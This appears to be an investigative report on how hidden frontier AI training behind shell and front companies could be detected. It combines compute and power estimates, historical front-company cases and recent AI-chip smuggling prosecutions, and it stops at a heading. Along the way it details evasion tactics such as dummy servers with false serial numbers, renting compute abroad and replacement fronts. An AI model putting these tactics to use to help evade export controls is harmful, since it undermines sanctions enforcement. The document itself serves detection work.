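# Detecting concealed frontier AI development behind shell companies and fronts

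## What concealed AI development means and what traces it leaves

Concealed frontier AI development is the training of highly capable AI models by a party that hides its role, often behind other companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* uses "frontier" for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Training such a model requires an enormous amount of computation on specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes large-scale work to mean thousands of these chips running for several months. Someone has to buy, house and power the chips and pay for it all, and a developer that wants to stay hidden can ask other companies to do each of these things.

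A shell company is a legal entity with little or no business of its own. Shells are lawful and common, and data-centre builders use them to buy land quietly. A front company presents a false business or purpose while it acts for someone else. The same company can be both, but a front may also have real offices, staff and revenue, which make it much harder to recognise. The beneficial owner of either is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if the paperwork names someone else.

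### Owner, location, activity, capability

Four things about an AI project can be secret: who owns it, where its computers are, what the computers are doing, and how capable the resulting model is. Discussions of "secret AI projects" often conflate these, but an investigator can uncover one without learning the others.

Shell companies and fronts mainly hide ownership. Even when nothing is concealed, the owner of the chips and the developer of the model are often different parties. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. So an investigator who finds the owner of a building full of chips may have found only the company that rents them to the developer.

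A company can also operate at a published address and misreport what it runs there. It might describe a training run as inference, the everyday use of a finished model to answer requests. Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks: accounting for what happens inside known data centres, and establishing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

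Capability is the hardest of the four to establish from outside. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify directly, even for their own developers. Outsiders therefore use the amount of computation as a proxy, but they can do so only if they know the model exists. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a database that covers only publicly known models. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period will probably be public, which is a reasonable guess for companies that sell their models but a weaker one for developers who are hiding their work.

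### Who would hide

The most obvious candidate for concealing AI development is a firm that is not allowed to buy advanced AI chips. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls and keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled US goods without a licence. The controls depend largely on the end user, the party that finally uses an exported item, rather than the buyers and shippers who handle it on the way. Officials call it diversion when an item goes to a user or place other than the declared one.

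The Entity List identifies companies by name, so a listed firm can try to evade it by forming a new company under a different name. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips* gives the example of Sugon, a banned Chinese firm said to have formed Nettrix to get Nvidia chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that setting up a shell company online costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while exposing what the shell has done can take years.

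A developer that can legally buy chips may still want to avoid disclosure duties, which in several jurisdictions begin once a training run passes a set size. Such a developer benefits from making one project look like separate projects run by unrelated customers.

States have their own reasons to conceal AI development. The OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) summarises reports of a secret US funding package to help agencies such as the NSA and CIA acquire AI chips and infrastructure. The summary mentions no front company, but it shows that a government can keep a purchase of this size off the public record through classification alone, which is much easier than setting up a fake trading firm.

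A company may also hide a site from its competitors for ordinary commercial reasons, even if it has nothing to hide from a regulator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that basic facts such as location and computing capacity can reveal other strategically sensitive information. Concealment by itself is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a firm protecting commercial secrets and one evading a rule can look identical in a company register.

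### From chip maker to developer

The hardware passes through several hands, and the openings for a front are unevenly spread among them.

Few companies operate at the top of the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the relevant chips, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. A shell company with only a website and a rented mailbox can't manufacture such chips. Server assemblers come next, typically mounting eight chips in a machine with processors, memory and network connections. They are mostly large firms with reputations to protect, but their customers may be anyone.

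Resellers are the first major gap in oversight. A distributor buys servers from an assembler and sells them on, sometimes to another distributor. The buyer named on the order may be a shell company, and its stated purpose may be false. CNAS points out that BIS relies largely on exporters to screen buyers, and that exporters have limited knowledge of their own distribution networks. In one case CNAS retells, a broker helped a Chinese buyer set up a Malaysian shell company to place the order. Licence conditions alone do not close this gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes US licences for chip sales to China that require the licensee to identify downstream users, and warns that buyers can redirect chips after import while shell entities obscure who benefits.

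The servers then need a data centre, which supplies power, cooling and network links. Its operator may own the servers or only rent space to their owner. A front can be the operator or a tenant, including a temporary tenant that holds chips where an inspector expects to see them until the inspection ends.

The cloud provider is the last link before the developer. It rents out computing time over a network, so no hardware needs to change hands. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a provider has billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its machines, and could probably use these to tell a large training run from other work and measure its size. It cannot check finer details, such as the kind of training data, without access to the customer's code and data. Billing records also don't establish who is behind a customer, so a front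 with a valid bank account looks the same as any other customer.

Renting also weakens export controls, because a firm that cannot import chips can rent them abroad. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) concerns firms doing this. An investigator who tracks only shipments will miss it, since the chips are at their declared location.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses trade and corporate records, describes three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach Chinese users: university purchases through uncredentialed suppliers, transshipment through South and Southeast Asia, and importers with opaque ownership.

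### How large is a frontier training run?

A front might have to hide a training run of 10^26 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The first known model above that size in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's median projection was for around 30 such models by the start of 2027. A 10^26 run is still large but no longer a record. In mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about five times as much compute.

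We assume the developer uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2023. Its peak speed at the usual 16-bit precision is 989 trillion operations per second, the Nvidia figure that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses in its training calculations. No large cluster reaches this peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training on up to 16,000 H100s, reports utilisation of 38 to 43 percent, so we use 40 percent.

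- Useful speed of one chip: 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per second.
- Useful work in a day of 86,400 seconds: about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP.
- Chip-days for the whole run: 10^26 ÷ (3.42 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million.

That is about 29,000 chips for 100 days or 10,000 chips for about 290 days, so a developer can reduce its footprint by running fewer chips for longer.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a figure of 1,453 watts per H100, including the rest of the computing equipment, so the cluster needs about 42 megawatts. Cooling and other losses multiply this by 1.1 to 1.7 on Epoch AI's assumptions, which gives 46 to 72 megawatts at the site's meter.

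The price estimate is rougher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025, held $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts. At the same cost per megawatt, the hardware for a 42-megawatt cluster would cost about $1 billion. CNAS reports a smuggler's order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, 29,000 chips would cost nearly $1.5 billion, so $1 billion is the right order of magnitude but may be a little low.

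Renting the chips for the run would cost between $105 million and $175 million. This assumes about 70 million chip-hours at $1.50 to $2.50 an hour, Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024. Renting therefore reduces the traceable spending to a small fraction of the purchase price and leaves no hardware purchase on the developer's books.

### The traces, and how much each is worth

Purchases are the most distinctive trace. Our 29,000 chips would fill more than 3,600 eight-chip servers, or about twelve orders the size of the smuggler's. A small trading company would have few innocent reasons to buy them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends tracking chips over hunting for rogue data centres, which it describes as likely to be difficult.

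*Introducing Plan A* relays an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that 98.5 percent of existing chips could be found through customer records and the size of the sites. The plan makes the large assumption that the United States and China cooperate in the search. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of over 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. If 1.5 percent of those went missing, that would be about 195,000, enough for six of our runs at once. Losses without cooperation are already larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025.

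A site's power use is harder to disguise than its ownership, but it is weaker evidence of the site's purpose. A site of this size may need a new grid connection, and *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests watching for connection requests alongside building permits, job advertisements and water use. Ordinary data centres leave the same traces, however. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and expresses doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from others. A state could also avoid the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce electricity on this scale.

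Payments of a billion dollars look odd in the accounts of a new company, but not in those of a large conglomerate or a defence ministry. Staff are a better clue than one might expect, because the same report estimates that only hundreds to thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. Those people have former colleagues, and some of them may talk. According to Baker and colleagues, whether they do depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

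All of these traces stand out only if the run happens somewhere unexpected. A large developer would not need a front company to hide a run of this size, because it could hide the run within its own fleet, where the traces would look normal. Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and our run would occupy less than 2 percent of that for 100 days.

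### Why the traces shrink

Newer chips do the same work with fewer units and less electricity. Epoch AI counts one Nvidia GB200 as 2.53 H100s and assumes 2,090 watts for each GB200. The table applies those figures to the 10^26 FLOP run at two utilisation rates.

| Chip | Utilisation | Chips needed for 100 days | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 21% | about 56,000 | 81 MW |
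| H100 | 40% | about 29,000 | 42 MW |
| GB200 | 21% | about 22,000 | 46 MW |
| GB200 | 40% | about 11,600 | 24 MW |

The lower rate occurs in practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 percent for training on Nvidia's B300, a chip with more than twice the H100's peak speed. At that rate, a B300 does only about a fifth more useful work than an H100 at 40 percent. At the other extreme, *Deep Ignorance* reports 56 percent, though on only 128 chips. An investigator who estimates the size of a training run from chip counts or power readings could therefore be off by a factor of two in either direction.

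The long-run trend is less uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that computation per watt rose 1.34-fold a year in leading machines, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report uses about 1.6-fold for chips. At those rates, the electricity needed for a fixed amount of training halves every 1.5 to 2.5 years. Better training methods shrink the trace further because they reach a given capability with fewer operations. A developer can also divide a run among several sites. Three clusters of under 10,000 H100s would draw about 14 megawatts each, which is ordinary for a data centre.

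Frontier projects remain visible because the computation they require is growing faster than hardware is improving. Epoch AI finds that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the power needs of the largest machines have doubled annually. Anyone determined to match the best models must therefore build something larger every year. Projects content to arrive a year or two late do become easier to miss.

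### Where an investigator would start

The easiest place to start is with old cases. CNAS describes AI-chip smugglers as following methods already used to supply Russia with sanctioned military goods, and an investigator who knows those methods will recognise them sooner. The investigator can then turn to the developers' own declarations, which are useful even when false because they provide claims to test.

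The next step is to find out who owns the companies named in the declarations, import records and property filings. Investigators then look at chip buyers and cloud customers, for whom quantities matter as much as identities. If a company with no visible business has taken delivery of several thousand servers, investigators should ask where the servers are and who is using them.

Investigators usually search for the building late. A photograph of a warehouse with cooling units on the roof is of little use until they have a reason to look at that warehouse, and the reason usually has to come from documents. Insiders and bank records can help at any stage, and a good tip may reverse the order, leading investigators from an engineer's complaint to a building and then to the company that owns it. Whatever the order, the chips sold, the power drawn and the money paid should in the end all be consistent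 with a cluster of roughly the same size.

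## How weapons programmes and sanctions evaders used front companies

Governments under embargo have bought weapons technology through front companies for decades, and inspectors, courts and public inquiries have reconstructed several of the networks in detail. The fronts varied widely. Iraq bought an established British factory, while some of the companies that supply Russia with chips seem to have little more than a name and an office. The Soviet Union went further and hid banned research inside a civilian organisation.

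### Iraq buys a toolmaker

In October 1987 a company called TMG Engineering bought a leading British toolmaker in Coventry that was close to bankruptcy, and soon renamed it Matrix Churchill. ExportControls.info's *Matrix Churchill Group*, which draws on seized company papers and a British public inquiry, recounts that Iraq controlled TMG, while the public heard that European and Middle Eastern investors had rescued the toolmaker. TMG's parent, TDG, owned 89 percent of TMG, and four Matrix Churchill directors held the rest. Safa al Habobi, who led Iraq's military procurement, chaired all three companies at the same time.

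The factory made computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal precisely and have civilian and military uses. Its export applications described civilian work, but the first machines went to Iraqi plants that made weapons such as artillery rocket shells. In 1989 and early 1990 the factory also made more than 600 parts for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. An American sister company handled over 180 Iraqi enquiries and took a commission of 2 to 7 percent.

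Iraq also used smaller front companies. Anees Wadi, an Iraqi expatriate, set up companies across Europe that could pose as end users, according to ExportControls.info. One of them bought 75 items for Iraq's enrichment work for about £1.25 million, a figure that SourceWatch's article *Roy Ricks* cites from Iraq's declaration to inspectors. UNMOVIC, the UN body that later inspected Iraq, describes a chain of brokers, bank accounts and transport companies that could obtain goods with false end-user certificates.

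Two senior Matrix Churchill officials were passing drawings and information to British intelligence, so it did not need to uncover any of this from outside. The government still let most of the sales go ahead because it wanted to protect its sources, feared losing the orders to other European countries, and underestimated how far Iraq's nuclear programme had come. When prosecutors later tried company officials for deceiving the licensing authorities, the defence showed that the government had known the truth and encouraged the exports, and the case collapsed in November 1992.

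American officials did no better. In February 1990 the State Department warned nine countries that Iraq was seeking glass-fibre technology for possible use in missiles and uranium enrichment. That spring the Commerce Department decided that a glass-fibre plant for TECHCORP, a known front for the missile programme, needed no export licence. It asked only for a letter promising that TECHCORP would not pass the technology to countries such as Libya and the Soviet Union. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* finds that the Commerce Department approved other sales knowing the equipment would reach Iraq's military programmes.

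Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the resulting embargo ended the buying in 1990, about three years after the factory was bought. Better detection would have made little difference to a government that already knew about the buying.

### The Khan network's unwitting factory

Abdul Qadeer Khan built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme through discreet purchases in Europe and later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya. His suppliers were a loose group of engineers and traders, some of whom had dealt with him since the 1980s. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) gives the best account of how they used a factory.

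Buhary Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, ordered components worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million) from SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering firm. The firm had about 30 permanent staff and belonged to a petroleum services group. Its workers thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. SCOPE machined 14 types of component from 300 tonnes of aluminium, which was not subject to export controls. It shipped them in four batches between December 2002 and August 2003 to a trading company in Dubai, the last destination shown in its paperwork.

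Tahir had also placed a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, in the factory. When a part was finished, Tinner collected its technical drawing and erased the copies on the computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff found this reasonable.

On 4 October 2003 officials searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, in the Italian port of Taranto and confiscated five containers bound for Libya. The containers held more than 25,000 aluminium parts in wooden boxes that still carried SCOPE's logo. The CIA and MI6 approached the Malaysian police five weeks later. The police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, who said they could not confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge without first knowing about the network. Tahir claimed that another consignment for Libya's centrifuge workshop passed through on the same ship.

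The Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE's managers knew nothing. This conclusion warrants some caution because it clears a Malaysian company and relies heavily on Tahir's statements. But the shipping records and the use of metal that was not subject to export controls support it, and they show that a network can use an honest manufacturer as its front.

Tahir said Libya first approached Khan in 1997, so the supply line had run for about six years. According to NTI, Pakistan's president pardoned Khan, who was placed under house arrest. The US State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) imposed sanctions on 13 people and three companies, and Dawn reports that the department believed the network had stopped operating.

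### Karl Lee changes the name on the invoice

Exposure had much less effect on the suppliers of Iran's missile programme. In June 2006 the US Treasury put LIMMT, a Chinese metals company, on its sanctions list. Its commercial manager, Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, then created new companies to receive the money. The US Treasury's *Treasury Designates Iranian Proliferation Network and Identifies New Aliases* names eight of them and quotes LIMMT telling a customer to pay "our following new company name and account number". LIMMT warned that the bank might otherwise block the money again.

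The fronts were thinly disguised. The US Department of Justice noted that many used LIMMT's address or a close variant of it. US prosecutors charged Li in 2014 with sanctions violations, fraud and money laundering. They counted more than 165 dollar transactions since 2006, worth over $8.5 million in all. The average transaction was roughly $52,000, small enough to look like ordinary trade in metals.

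Li's network was vulnerable because it used dollars, and foreign banks usually settle dollar payments through accounts they hold at banks in the United States. Investigators could not reach Li's own money in China, so they seized $6.9 million from the American accounts of the banks his fronts had used. The Treasury listed eight more fronts the same day. China's foreign ministry rejected the charges, RFE/RL reported, and Li remained a fugitive.

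Nine years later prosecutors charged another man, Xiangjiang Qiao, with supplying Iran through one of Li's companies from 2019 to 2022. The indictment revealed another company, Lexing, which had allegedly received two payments of several thousand dollars each. Li may have been in a Chinese prison by then. Krzyzaniak (2023), in *Karl Lee's Network Lives On*, calls the evidence for his imprisonment circumstantial, but finds better evidence that the main factory was still operating, including company records and a satellite image of a truck outside its warehouse. If the charges are true, the network kept operating despite sanctions and possibly despite Li's imprisonment.

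### Glocom, a company that nobody had registered

Glocom sold military radios and advertised itself as a Malaysian company, but it was not in Malaysia's company register. It had appeared at arms fairs in Southeast Asia since 2006. Two companies that were registered there, International Golden Services and International Global Systems, acted in its name. The UN Panel of Experts (2017), which monitored sanctions on North Korea for the Security Council, traced the operation to Pan Systems' Pyongyang office, which North Korea's main intelligence agency ran.

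Pan Systems was also the name of a real company in Singapore. Its director told the panel that he had agreed to an unofficial Pyongyang office in the late 1990s and had known nothing about its activities for ten years. The panel found that the office's North Korean director had met him regularly in Singapore in recent years. The Singapore company's name gave the Pyongyang office access to foreign-currency accounts that local companies could not open.

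Glocom bought common electronics, casings and transport from more than 20 suppliers, mostly in China, Hong Kong and Singapore. One radio that cost about $8,000 contained five circuit cards worth about $15 in total. An export official who examined those cards would have had no reason to stop them.

The case opened in July 2016, when a UN member state intercepted 45 boxes being flown from China to Eritrea. The boxes held radios with Glocom labels, and the rucksacks in the shipment were stiffened with Korean cigarette packaging and labels reading "made in DPR Korea". The panel then found in commercial databases that the shipper's majority owner was also a director of the company behind a suspect cargo to Eritrea in 2012. Bank records identified the suppliers and showed payments from Hong Kong companies that had cleared through New York.

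In February 2014 Malaysian police arrested three North Koreans on suspicion of smuggling $450,000 in cash out of the country. The three said they represented Pan Systems Pyongyang, but apparently nobody followed that lead to Glocom at the time.

Malay Mail (2018) reports that exposed North Korean fronts usually disappear and sometimes return under another name. Glocom kept its name. Its website went down after the UN panel wrote to the Malaysian companies, and The National reports that a new one without Malaysian contacts appeared that December. Defense News' *Sanctioned North Korean arms makers find new cover in Russia's shadow* (2025) describes a Glocom sale to Ethiopia in 2022 and a new missile component in its 2024 catalogue. Glocom outlasted the UN panel, whose renewal Russia vetoed in 2024.

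### Russia's chip traders

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments cut off supplies of the foreign electronics it needed in bulk. Reuters and the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, obtained Russian customs records and found electronics still arriving through Hong Kong, Turkey and other trading hubs. The Moscow Times' *Russia Sources Sanctions-Busting $2.6B in Tech Since Invading Ukraine* (2022) puts these imports at $2.6 billion or more between April and October. They included at least $777 million of products made by US manufacturers such as Intel and AMD, which said they had not shipped them.

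Many of the traders supplying technology to Russia were new. Cyprus Mail's *The supply chain that keeps tech flowing to Russia* (2022) gives the example of Fortap, a St Petersburg importer founded that April. *The illicit flow of technology to Russia* (Krolik and Mozur, 2024), a New York Times investigation, found at least four companies at one apparently empty seventh-floor office in Hong Kong. One of the chip buyers was called Olax Finance. The investigation put Russia's purchases of restricted chips since the invasion of Ukraine at nearly $4 billion.

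Investigators had names and quantities from the customs records within eight months, but publicity did not stop the trade. Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2023) cites an analysis that found Russian imports of dual-use chips and similar goods in late 2022 were 25 percent above their pre-war level. A former US official in Hong Kong, quoted in another Re: Russia review, expected new companies to replace any that were sanctioned. By 2026 Hong Kong firms were still supplying European technology to Russia, according to ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026).

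Kossek and Stewart (2024) offer a more favourable reading in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, citing the rising cost and complexity of Russian purchases as a sign that the controls work. Both readings can be right, since a buyer with enough money can pay the extra cost and still get the goods. Prosecutors also win individual cases. Maxim Marchenko, a Russian living in Hong Kong, used three shell companies to obtain military-grade displays and pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024, according to the trade-data company Sayari.

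### Biopreparat hides the laboratory

Unlike the fronts in these cases, which bought things for a programme elsewhere, Biopreparat was itself part of the weapons programme. A top-secret Soviet edict of 1971 created it, and its ostensible business was civilian pharmaceuticals. The following year the Soviet Union signed the convention that banned biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and production plants that worked on such weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the health and agriculture ministries and the Academy of Sciences.

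The cover worked partly because much of it was real. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so an institute had an ordinary reason to hire microbiologists and buy laboratory equipment. Secrecy inside the government also helped. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a paper from the US National Defense University, describes a special clearance that few officials held. It also mentions a two-volume study, based on interviews with senior Soviet military planners in the early 1990s, in which the word "biological" never appears.

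The Soviet biological weapons programme left physical traces. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military institute in Sverdlovsk whose stated purpose was hygiene research, and the wind carried them over the city and six villages. Yet outsiders learned the programme's full size only after two senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and another in 1992, when Biopreparat was about 18 years old. Pasechnik had directed one of its four main institutes, according to the University of Maryland (2013). Russian officials acknowledged the programme for a few years, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* records that Russia has since gone back to denying it.

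### The cases side by side

The times in the table run from each front's earliest clear activity to its first public or official exposure. They are approximate, and for Iraq they do not account for what British intelligence knew privately.

| Case | Type of front | Time before exposure | What exposed it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, Matrix Churchill | Purchased factory with a hidden owner | 3 years | Seized papers, UN inspections | War and embargo ended the buying |
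| Khan's supplies to Libya | Unwitting factory, Dubai traders | 6 years | Search of a ship | Network apparently closed |
| LIMMT's first replacement companies | Traders with shared addresses | Under 3 years | Payments and messages to customers | More replacements, allegedly active to 2022 |
| Glocom | Unregistered brand, two Malaysian companies | 10 years | Intercepted air cargo, then bank records | Still advertising in 2024 |
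| Russian electronics | New importers, Hong Kong and Turkish traders | 8 months | Customs records | Trade continued into 2026 |
| Biopreparat | Civilian state organisation | 18 years | Defector | Brief admission, then denial |

The Russian traders were discovered fastest because their goods appeared in customs records that outsiders could buy. Biopreparat took longest, and it is the only front in the table that could do its main work without foreign trade. Two cases do not prove much, but foreign trade plausibly makes a front easier to detect, because each foreign supplier, bank or port gives someone another chance to notice it.

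### Recurring warning signs

Five signs turn up repeatedly in the trading cases:

- The buyer is new and has no trading history, like Fortap, which appeared within weeks of the sanctions.
- Supposedly separate companies share an address or a director. King's College London (2013) found a post office box that linked one Iranian company to another that the UN had already named as a missile front.
- The goods do not fit the business. King's College London points out that LIMMT, a metals company, tried to buy gyroscopes.
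- The goods go to a trader in a hub such as Dubai or Hong Kong, and the supplier's paperwork ends there.
- A new company takes over the customers of one that has just come under sanctions, often with a request to pay into a different account.

None of these signs proves anything alone. Honest start-ups also have no history, and thousands of lawful companies in Hong Kong share the address of the agent who registered them. The signs are more useful in combination, especially when they connect an unknown company to a known one. The UN panel linked the 2016 radio shipment to the 2012 cargo through a single shared name.

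A more serious weakness is that the signs mostly identify cheap fronts, and an AI developer that can spend a billion dollars on chips can surely afford to buy a respectable company. Matrix Churchill had a long history, a real factory and products that fitted its business. Only a change of owner and a sudden dependence on one customer would have revealed it as a front. By 1990, about 80 percent of its projects division's work was for Iraq. SCOPE would have passed most checks too. Company registers may also contain nothing useful, since the UN panel saw North Korea turning to companies in China and Hong Kong whose registration papers show no North Korean connection.

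Replacement firms are the best-documented problem. Governments have responded with ownership rules that extend sanctions on a listed party to the companies it owns, but these rules help only if someone can establish who owns a company.

### How much of this applies to AI

We cannot estimate from these cases how often concealment fails, because almost every network in the historical record is there because somebody exposed it. If investigators have uncovered ten networks, the true number could be twelve or a hundred. The table also omits any front that has operated undiscovered for 25 years, so the real average time to exposure is probably longer than the table suggests.

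The Iraqi case partly avoids this problem because inspectors could enter the country after the war and count equipment. By the end of 1992 they had found 150 Matrix Churchill machine tools and were still looking for another 100. They had yet to locate 40 percent of the machines they were after, even with a UN mandate and a known manufacturer. This is one type of equipment in one defeated country, and some of the missing machines may have been harmless, but the case is still a better guide to what searches miss than successful prosecutions are.

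Centrifuge parts are specialised, and Khan's customers had to have many of them made to order. A single order for AI chips is easier to explain, because they are standard products that a reseller can stock and sell to anyone. The Russian trade is the closest parallel in this respect, and US prosecutors describe similar traders in their cases against alleged AI-chip smugglers.

The scale of spending needed for frontier AI makes it easier to detect. The hardware for the 10^26 FLOP training run described earlier would cost between $1 billion and $1.5 billion. At the average size of Li's alleged payments, a buyer would need more than 19,000 transfers to reach the lower figure. A network like LIMMT or Glocom could not hide that much money in routine trade. Russia did move such sums, and its $2.6 billion in seven months would have paid for the cluster in about three to four months. But it used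 importers from across its economy, the trade showed up in customs data, and the chips went to many separate users. A developer has to bring its chips together in one or a few places with tens of megawatts of power, whereas SCOPE needed a workshop with 30 people.

The same run could finish in about 100 days, while the quickest exposure in the table took eight months. On that record, the developer would finish the model before anyone knew of it. Late discovery also sets an AI developer back less than it did Libya, which lost the parts on the BBC China when officials took them off the ship. Confiscating a developer's chips does not remove copies of the model it has already trained, though late exposure could still stop the next, larger model.

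The analogy is weakest when a developer rents computing power. Libya and Iraq could not rent centrifuges from a foreign company, so they had to import equipment and risk a search. A developer that rents has no cargo to intercept. The warning signs above that depend on shipping therefore disappear, but those about the customer remain: its age, its connections, the source of its money and whether its stated business could need so many chips.

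Biopreparat is the better precedent for a large developer that hides a project inside its own data centres. Its institutes did real civilian work, and their staff and equipment looked normal for that work. The trade data and company registers that exposed Russia's suppliers would have revealed little about Biopreparat, but a scientist who had run one of its institutes could describe it.

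## How front companies have bought AI chips

Little is documented about how front companies have bought AI chips, and courts have tested little of that record. US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). Some have pleaded guilty, but the largest company under suspicion, Megaspeed of Singapore, had faced no charges by the start of December 2026. Press reports often combine chips that reached China with chips that someone only tried to send there, so the sums they give need to be read with care.

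### Fronts inside the United States

Prosecutors allege that the owners of Janford Realtor in Tampa, Florida, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used the company to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four shipments. Two allegedly carried 400 A100s, a chip from 2020, between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. The group allegedly received $3.89 million from China. Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025, including a man whose Alabama electronics company allegedly supplied chips.

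An American address helps a front because a sale within the country needs no export licence. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, points out that even Chinese firms can buy advanced chips freely if they operate in the United States. The seller sees a domestic order, and the chips are exported later.

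Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). The $160 million usually cited for the case covers H100 and H200 chips that Hsu "exported and attempted to export", yet FDD describes the whole amount as sent to China. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 chips believed to have arrived. At $30,000 to $50,000 each, they would be worth $53 million to $89 million, or perhaps a third to a little over half of the $160 million.

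Hsu's case was part of Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced that December. The operation also led to charges against the owner of a New York technology company and the head of a Virginia IT firm. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring separately with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company, according to California Insider's *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips*. If that is true, at least some of the chips were meant for a company that works on AI, whereas in most smuggling cases the chips are traced only as far as a broker.

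### Super Micro and the $2.5 billion

In March 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two other men connected to the firm. The prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers and pass most of them to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The indictment does not charge Super Micro.

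The $2.5 billion is the value of what the Southeast Asian company bought. Epoch AI finds that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, all from April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that the buyer could not have stored or used so many machines and that most of them went on to China. Epoch AI therefore models the diverted amount as between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, which seems a fair reading of an unproven indictment. FDD gives $150 million for April and May, but Epoch AI's $510 million is safer because it comes from the text of the indictment. An FBI official was also imprecise about the total, describing in the Department of Justice announcement a conspiracy to sell "billions of dollars' worth" of servers to buyers in China. That refers to the alleged plan and leaves open how much arrived.

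The defendants allegedly prepared for inspections by setting out dummy servers with false serial numbers, so an inspector who only counted machines would have found the expected number. BIS had stopped shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the charges became public, according to Epoch AI.

### An order that failed

A smaller case from the same month is more encouraging. Prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through buyers in Thailand. In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, for $170 million. The Department of Justice alleges that the purchase fell through after the chip maker tried and failed to verify the Thai end user the following February. English then allegedly tried to order another 500 servers for a second Thai company and signed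 a certificate naming it as the end user, but that attempt also failed.

The alleged messages between the three men, which Gerut takes from court records, show that the disguise took little effort. Kelly drafted a pitch that mentioned buyers in China, and within half an hour Zheng told him to delete every reference to the country. When Kelly admired another company's convincing website and financial records, English answered that he had faked his own weeks earlier. The checks worked in this case because the chip maker looked for the end user instead of relying on the certificate.

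### Megaspeed

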